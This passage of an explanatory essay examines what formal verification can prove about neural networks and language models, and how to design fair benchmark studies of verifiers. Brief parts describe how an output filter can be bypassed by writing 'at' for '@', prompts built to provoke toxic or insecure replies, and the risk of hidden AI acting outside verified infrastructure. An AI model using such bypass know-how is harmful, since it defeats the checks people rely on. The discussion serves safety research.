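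If the vectors had only two numbers, three variants of "Are you a robot?" might give (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3). The box would run from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first number and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. If the classifier passes verification, it classifies every point in that box as the question. A fourth variant at (0.45, 0.3) would lie outside the box, so the proof wouldn't cover it. Nobody can tell which new sentences fall inside without running the embedding model on them, and anyone who has done that can run the classifier as well.

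The box could also contain points produced by the wrong sentences. If "I am not a robot" produced (0.3, 0.4), the proof would guarantee that the classifier mistakes it for the question. The verifier cannot detect this because it checks only points, not sentences. Refutations have a similar weakness, since a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces.

A proof about sentences would have to include the embedding model, and so would face all the difficulties of verifying attention. Replacing or retraining that model also changes the vectors, so the old boxes no longer describe the same sentences. The safeNLP proofs are therefore sound for a small classifier, but they provide very little evidence about how a chatbot handles medical questions.

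### The dispute over proofs for advanced AI

Some researchers want proofs about what advanced AI can do in the physical world, which makes the specification problem much larger. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable advanced AI. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a framework that combines a formal model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that nobody should expect strong guarantees of this kind in the near term.

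Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even a perfect software proof would leave the other 80 percent. Omohundro replies that physicists have complete laws for everyday phenomena, and that engineers have formal models and design rules based on them. This shows that a formal model of a machine is possible in principle, but engineers fill such models with measurements and approximations. As with the cersyve certificates, the proof holds only as far as those are accurate.

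Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. The necessary data would also be missing. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Defenders of the proposals answer that this objection applies to a broader claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. Their example is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating anybody. This is a good reply, but the guarantee then doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

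Both sides expect AI to help with proofs, but they disagree about how much this would achieve. Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. He also pointed out that a simple trusted program can check a proof even if an untrusted AI wrote it. AI systems have become much better at formal mathematics since then, which supports him on this point. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with theorem proving. He objected that the bottleneck is the models and specifications, which a better prover doesn't supply.

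Finally, Dickson asks how users could know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes, or that an online chatbot runs the verified network. Advocates propose tamper-detecting hardware. For the chatbot, a cryptographic proof of computation could show that an answer came from a particular network, but not that the hardware around the network is intact.

A critic asked Omohundro whether he meant to prove that something like a human brain always acts safely. He answered that his focus was infrastructure: software without security holes, sound cryptography and hardware that leaks no secrets. He wants engineers to design these systems to be verifiable, an approach that certified training applies to neural networks on a small scale. Dickson's case is strong against promises that a chatbot will never misinform anyone, but much weaker against a proof that a lock opens only with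 the right key. However, a powerful AI might act outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro concedes that hidden AI systems are potentially a huge problem.

### Verifying a filter or another small part

A small program around a large model can sometimes guarantee a property without any proof about the model. One test by Wadhwa and colleagues involves 3,294 email addresses from a leaked collection. Suppose a filter withholds every reply that contains one of these addresses. Ordinary software verification could prove the filter correct, and then no listed address could leave the system verbatim, whatever the prompt or the model's size. The model could still reveal an address by writing "at" instead of "@". Wadhwa and colleagues note that external filters don't help once a model's weights are public, because anyone can run the model without the filters.

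For controllers, engineers can split up the verification using assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that the system is safe if one component satisfies a given property, and separately prove that the component satisfies it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes this for systems that contain neural networks.

The one-state machine from the closed-loop example shows the advantage. Each step adds the controller's output u to the state x. Suppose the controller promises that

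−x ≤ u ≤ 0, for every x from 0 to 2

Then the new state x + u lies between 0 and x, so a machine that starts between 0 and 2 stays in that range forever. The verifier only has to check the condition for a single decision, and u = −0.5·ReLU(x) satisfies it. When interval arithmetic was applied to the whole loop for the same machine, its bounds on the state were too loose after two steps.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) builds such proofs with Vehicle. From one specification, Vehicle can produce a training objective, queries for the verifier Marabou, and definitions for the theorem prover that checks the proof about the rest of the system. The guarantee covers the complete system as modelled, but the network still has to be small enough for a verifier to handle.

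Compositional verification doesn't yet offer a way to split a language model into parts that can be verified separately. The 2018 proposal identifies choosing suitable assumptions as its main challenge. An aircraft controller has a natural boundary where engineers can state what each side must guarantee to the other. But only long lists of numbers pass between, say, the sixth and seventh layers of a language model, and nobody knows what property of those numbers would ensure harmless text.

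### Short proofs from a model's internal mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, might supply such promises. The two cuts that proved y ≤ 2 for the small network without splitting are a simple example. An explanation of a large network could shorten a proof about it in the same way, by showing which combinations of values cannot occur.

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Better explanations of how the networks worked allowed shorter proofs. A major difficulty was that the explanations didn't account for all of the weights. A proof has to allow for the worst effect of each unexplained part, and these allowances add up.

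This guarantee covers accuracy on a toy task. For a large language model, researchers would need an explanation precise enough to bound the effect of everything it leaves out, which is a much stricter requirement than explaining most of the model's behaviour.

### Bounds for one prompt

BEAVER works on large language models with up to 70 billion parameters because it analyzes one prompt at a time. It explores the tree of possible replies, starting with the most likely ones, and a fixed program checks each complete reply. Suppose replies with a total probability of 0.6 have passed, replies totaling 0.1 have failed, and the remaining 0.3 is unexplored. The probability of an acceptable reply then lies between 0.6 and 0.9. These limits are certain, unlike an estimate from sampling, and they tighten as the search continues.

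Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable reply is below 0.9, and safe otherwise. A "safe" prompt can therefore still produce a bad reply one time in ten. They tested 300 prompts per task, each with added instructions meant to provoke bad replies. These are the results for three of the five models:

| Model | Toxic text: risky, safe, undecided | Insecure code: risky, safe, undecided |
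|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54, 142, 104 | 103, 54, 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281, 1, 18 | 117, 59, 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279, 1, 20 | 155, 25, 120 |

The analysis took about two minutes per prompt on one H100 server card, or on two cards for the largest model. The smallest model has 4 billion parameters, which take up 8 GB as 16-bit numbers, so a 12 GB consumer card could probably run the same analysis on it more slowly.

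The replies had at most 32 tokens, about two dozen words, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. The result for one prompt also doesn't apply to the same prompt with a comma added. These proofs therefore cover the smallest sets of inputs of all, even though they concern by far the largest networks.

To cover more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled them at random and added a statistical step. In a test with the leaked addresses, they found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the prompts in their collection were risky for every model. NNV's statistical method also doesn't depend on a network's architecture, because it only requires running the network. Tumlin and colleagues report its use on large networks that mark regions in lung X-rays.

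Testing on random prompts can give statistical guarantees for any model the tester can run, but these guarantees don't cover prompts that an attacker chooses, and showing that failures are very rare takes many prompts. To claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one prompt in a million fails, a tester needs about three million random prompts without a failure.

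## What evidence would settle the question

Nobody can refute the bare statement that verification is feasible on ordinary hardware. A supporter can always point to a small network that a laptop verifies in seconds, and a sceptic can always name a network that no laptop can handle. To be testable, the claim has to name the networks, the properties, the machine and the time:

If someone draws a network and a property at random from class C, machine M gives a correct, checkable answer within time T with probability at least q.

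For example, C could be the ReLU controllers with at most ten inputs in one manufacturer's products, M a desktop with a 12 GB graphics card, T one hour and q 90 percent. A checkable answer is either a counterexample that anyone can replay or a proof certificate that a separate program accepts. The time and memory needed to produce and check the certificate count towards the limits.

Suppose a study samples 300 networks, with one property for each, and the machine settles 270 of the properties. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share settled runs from about 86 to 93 percent. That interval supports the claim for q = 85 percent, refutes it for q = 95 percent and leaves q = 90 percent open.

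A verifier could meet the first threshold by finding counterexamples alone, so the claim also needs a second threshold for the share of properties it proves among those that nobody refuted.

The class also has to specify which operations the networks use. The three graphics card tools in König's experiments together solved 92 percent of the digit instances on plain ReLU networks, but only 32 percent (128 of 400) on networks that also use max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values.

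### Networks and properties from actual use

König calls a benchmark representative if its difficulty matches that of real-world instances, and diverse if it covers a wide range of difficulties. He sampled his 79 networks from the verification literature, so they represent the networks on which researchers test verifiers. His study doesn't address whether they also represent the networks people use.

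To address the question, researchers would draw networks at random from a list of those in use, such as every network above some number of downloads in a public repository. Many entries will be fine-tuned copies of a few originals, so the researchers should draw an original first and then one of its copies. Otherwise, copies of one popular network could fill the sample.

A study of feasibility has to include networks that no verifier can read and count them as unsettled, because their owners have no proof. König ran each tool only on the types of network it supports, which is fair when comparing tools but not when measuring feasibility.

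The people responsible for each network should write its requirements in plain language before anyone runs a verifier, because knowing what verifiers handle well may lead them to choose easier properties unintentionally. Two other people from outside the tool teams should then independently translate each requirement into VNN-LIB. Any difference between their versions points to a mistake or an ambiguity. The study should also report how many requirements nobody could translate, which may be the most important number for networks that process camera images.

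### Machines, settings and memory

The same instances should run on several grades of computer:

| Machine | Cores | Main memory | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 6 | 16 GB | none |
| Typical desktop | 8 | 32 GB | 12 GB |
| Expensive desktop | 16 | 128 GB | 24 GB |
| Competition machine with the A10G | 16 | 128 GB | 24 GB |

The table includes the rented competition machine because it would show how well VNN-COMP results carry over to the other three. This comparison became easier in 2026, when Ladner and colleagues published the competition's evaluation platform, which runs the same benchmark scripts in a container on a local server. They intended it for teams testing their tools before submission, but it could presumably run on a desktop too.

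The researchers should fix the version of each tool before they draw the sample, and run it with default settings. Experts could then tune the tools on a separate set of networks and repeat the experiment. The difference between the default and tuned results would show how much a user loses by not being an expert. The researchers should also run a minimal tool such as SuperSimple to show how many instances need no splitting.

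For each run, the study should record peak main memory and peak graphics memory separately. A peak on a large machine can overstate how much memory a verifier needs, because some tools, such as Scepter, set their batch sizes to fit the memory available. Repeating the runs with graphics memory capped at 8, 12 and 16 GB would show whether a smaller card is enough and how much longer the runs take.

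All this is feasible. With 300 networks, five properties each and a limit of one hour, a tool needs at most 1,500 hours per machine, or about nine weeks. Three tools on four machines would need at most about two years of machine time, much less than the 17 years that König and colleagues used. The capped runs would add to this total.

### Timeouts as incomplete observations

If a verifier stops at 100 seconds without an answer, the instance takes it longer than 100 seconds, but the run doesn't show how much longer. Leaving such runs out of the average time makes the verifier look faster than it is. Counting each one as 100 seconds still makes the average too low, but by less.

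Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a study early, and they often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It multiplies the shares of instances that remain unsettled at each step, counting only those still running at that time. Here is the calculation for five instances with different time limits:

| Time | What happens | Running until then | Estimated share unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
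| 10 s | settled | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 40 s | settled | 4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 100 s | limit reached | 3 | 0.60 |
| 200 s | settled | 2 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 300 s | limit reached | 1 | 0.30 |

An estimated 70 percent of such instances settle within 200 seconds. Simple counting gives 60 percent because it assumes that the run that stopped at 100 seconds would not have finished by 200.

The method assumes that the time limit does not depend on difficulty, which is false for some competition data. In the ReluSplitter benchmark, for example, the rewritten networks get three times the usual limit because they are harder. A new study can avoid the problem by giving every instance the same limit. The curve is then the share of instances settled by each time, up to the limit.

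More time on the same machine wouldn't help a run that runs out of memory or one where an incomplete method returns "unknown". The study should therefore count these runs as permanently unsettled on that machine and report them separately from timeouts. It should also draw separate curves for proofs and counterexamples, because attacks often find counterexamples within seconds.

Benchmarks also need to report start-up time separately. Kaulen and colleagues measured about 6 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 0.9 seconds for nnenum on trivial networks. On the first ACAS Xu instance of 2025, the two tools took 8.45 and 1.42 seconds, so most of the difference is probably start-up. This matters to a user who verifies thousands of small properties, but not to one who needs a single hard proof.

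### How many networks the study needs

In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 instances, proving 17 and refuting one. If these were a random sample from some larger set of instances, how low could the true success rate be? A tool with success rate L settles n independent instances in a row with probability L^n. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of L at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

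L^n = 0.05

The bound is about 85 percent for n = 18 and about 98 percent for the 186 ACAS Xu instances, all of which were settled.

Neither number applies to other networks. The VGG-16 benchmark varies the images and the pixels but has only one network. Even if someone had drawn VGG-16 at random from a class of large networks, that would be one success in one trial, which gives L = 5 percent. The 45 ACAS Xu networks share one design and one task. Counting each as an independent draw gives L of about 94 percent, but only for further networks of that design. For other designs, ACAS Xu is closer to a single observation.

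Running more properties on the same few networks doesn't show how often a verifier will time out on other networks. On Konstantin Kaulen's six certified classifiers, α,β-CROWN timed out on 4.99 percent of 60,000 tasks. Treating the tasks as independent gives an interval of 4.8 to 5.2 percent, but the rates for individual networks ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 percent. Treating the six networks as the units of observation widens the interval to about 0 to 10 percent, and even that assumes they are a random sample, which they aren't.

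The relevant sample size is the number of independently drawn networks. Suppose a network counts as a success if the machine proves or disproves all its properties within the time limit. Showing a success rate of at least 95 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 59 networks with no failures, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. It takes 93 networks if one fails and 124 if two fail.

A study of 59 networks would often miss its target even if the claim were true. The table compares it with a study of 300 networks, which can allow eight failures:

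| True success rate | Chance that all 59 succeed | Chance that at most 8 of 300 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 3% |
| 97% | 17% | 45% |
| 99% | 55% | over 99% |

If the true rate is 99 percent, the small study fails to confirm the claim almost half the time. A researcher who expects a rate near 97 percent should sample many more than 300 networks or test a lower threshold, such as 90 percent.

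### Changing one thing at a time

A random sample shows how often verification succeeds, but it doesn't reveal why it fails. For that, researchers can train a series of networks that differ in only one respect:

| What varies | Values | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 neurons per layer | 4 layers, 28 × 28 inputs, ε = 2/255 |
| Depth | 2, 4, 8, 16 layers | 256 neurons per layer, 28 × 28 inputs, ε = 2/255 |
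| Input size | 14 × 14, 28 × 28, 56 × 56, 112 × 112 | 4 layers of 256 neurons, ε = 2/255 |
| Perturbation radius | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 4 layers of 256 neurons, 28 × 28 inputs |

Each setting needs perhaps 20 networks, trained from different random starting weights, because two networks of the same size can differ a lot in how hard they are to verify. A wider network also learns different weights, so the researchers should record its accuracy and its number of unstable neurons. Otherwise they might mistake an effect of training for an effect of width. They should run the whole series twice, once with ordinary training and once with certified training.

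This design can't detect combined effects. A larger radius might make verification slightly harder in a network with two layers but much harder in one with sixteen, so the study also needs some settings that change two factors together.

Parts of such a series already exist. König tested nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. The networks with two inputs come in eight sizes, with up to 67 million parameters, and their proposer generated 30 random examples of each. But α,β-CROWN and several other tools solved all 32 instances that the competition used in 2025, so the series can't show where those tools' limits lie. nnenum solved only 18.

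### Why a fitted curve is weak evidence

It is tempting to measure running times on small networks and extend the curve to large ones. Suppose a proof takes 1 second with 10 unstable neurons, 2 seconds with 20 and 4 seconds with 30. With x as the number of unstable neurons divided by ten, both of these formulas fit the measurements exactly:

time = 2^(x − 1)

time = 0.5x² − 0.5x + 1

One formula predicts that verification takes 512 seconds at 100 neurons and six days at 200, while the other predicts 46 seconds and about three minutes. More measurements in the same range would help distinguish the two, but many other formulas would still fit those measurements and give different predictions for larger networks.

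What determines the runtime can also change beyond the tested range. Small instances may need no splitting, so their runtimes can't be used to estimate how fast the number of cases grows once splitting starts. At some size the program fills the graphics memory and slows down or stops. Timeouts make the runtime curve too flat, because the largest networks in the range contribute only their easiest instances.

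Predictions that verifiers will fail are no more reliable. A curve fitted to the ACAS Xu times of 2017 would not have predicted that verifiers would settle every instance in under two minutes, because the improvement came largely from new algorithms. Researchers can test a fitted curve by leaving out the largest networks, predicting their times and then measuring them. If the predictions are accurate, researchers can place some trust in the curve slightly beyond the measured range, perhaps for networks twice as large, but not for networks a thousand times as large.

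### What software verification does differently

SV-COMP, a competition for tools that verify ordinary programs, has run for longer than VNN-COMP. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, by Beyer and Strejček, describes its fifteenth edition, which had 36,402 tasks with C programs and 1,731 with Java programs. The C tasks alone were about ten times as many as the instances in VNN-COMP 2026.

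Every verification task comes with an expected verdict, so the organisers can detect a false proof even if no other tool finds the error. The expected verdicts can be wrong, and participants may challenge them. The organisers freeze the tasks about two weeks before the end of a training phase and do not score any task that changes afterwards.

SV-COMP also has separate programs called validators that check the verifiers' answers. In 2026, 16 validators for C programs analysed 229,118 witnesses, which are files that support a verdict. A violation witness describes how the program goes wrong. A correctness witness typically records facts that hold throughout a loop, and the validator uses them to redo the proof. This takes more work than checking a complete certificate, but the organisers cut its time limit from 15 to 5 minutes of processor time. For C programs, SV-COMP doesn't support correctness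 witnesses for memory safety or for data races, which are conflicts between parts of a program that run at the same time.

The tasks are in a public repository that anyone can contribute to, and the organisers reuse and extend them each year. The number of C tasks grew from 33,353 in 2025 to 36,402 in 2026. The organisers also keep running some verifiers that no longer have an active team. Doing the same with neural network verifiers would be useful too, because running an old tool on new tasks shows whether the tools have improved or the tasks have become easier.

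In 2026, SV-COMP added a category that counts only proofs, alongside its existing category that counts only the violations a tool finds. VNN-COMP could also rank tools separately on proofs and violations without rerunning anything, since its results already include both counts.

SV-COMP's tasks aren't a random sample of software either. Contributors choose what to submit, and developers can inspect results during the training phase and adapt their tools. But some tasks now come from software in use. The number of tasks based on a module of Intel's TDX security technology rose from 146 to 836, and a tool called ARG-V turns Java projects from GitHub into verification tasks. A similar tool for neural networks could collect models from public repositories, but it couldn't supply the properties to verify, because neural networks have few requirements as universal as "never reads invalid memory"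 is for C programs.

### What the VNN-COMP organisers have proposed

At the end of their 2025 report, Kaulen and colleagues listed ideas for later competitions. Several of them would supply parts of the evidence described here. The table compares them with the rules and changes that Ladner and colleagues describe for 2026:

| Idea in the 2025 report | The 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Scored benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year | Not among the listed changes |
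| Less tuning of tools | Developers still supply the settings |
| A mode for processing instances in batches | Not among the listed changes |
| Stricter tests of soundness | Stricter replay of counterexamples, larger SoundnessBench |
| Proofs for "unsat" answers, as a longer-term goal | Not required |

The organisers made most progress on soundness. They now replay every counterexample with one fixed version of the reference software, so others can reproduce the verdict. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline counterexample could still change with different software. SoundnessBench grew from 50 to 60 instances, and its description no longer states that every property is false, a statement that a developer could have exploited.

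The lack of a tracking set matters because the instances change even when a benchmark keeps its name. On the VNN-COMP website, the organisers ask proposers for scripts that generate instances from a random seed. The best tools solved all 62 instances on the Collins Aerospace networks in both 2025 and 2026, but 39 of the results were proofs in 2025 and 45 in 2026. The networks are presumably the same, so the difference must come from the properties that the script drew. The organisers could keep using new instances, which make it harder to tune a tool to particular cases, and still measure progress, as fixed instances would allow, by running last year's winner, unchanged, on this year's instances.

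### Is there a population to sample from?

A critic could object that all these statistics depend on a population of neural networks that isn't well defined. Nobody has a list of all neural networks, most companies keep theirs private, and any list would be out of date within months. It is also unclear what counts as one network, since a single model can have thousands of slightly different copies.

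The objection correctly rules out giving a percentage for neural networks in general, but not for a specific list of them. For example, "all ONNX models in this repository with more than a thousand downloads in 2026" is a finite set that anyone can sample at random. The result holds for that list in that year. Extending it to other networks requires judging how similar they are, which becomes easier if studies of several different lists agree.

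Properties are harder to collect, because no repository lists what people require of their networks. The study can only define them as the requirements that a network's maintainers write down when asked. Other people might write different ones. Researchers can measure how much this matters by asking two groups about the same networks and comparing the share of each group's properties that verifiers settle.

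Whoever chooses the list could still choose an easy one. Publishing the list, the sampling method and the thresholds in advance would let critics object before the first run, and a sceptic could nominate a second list.
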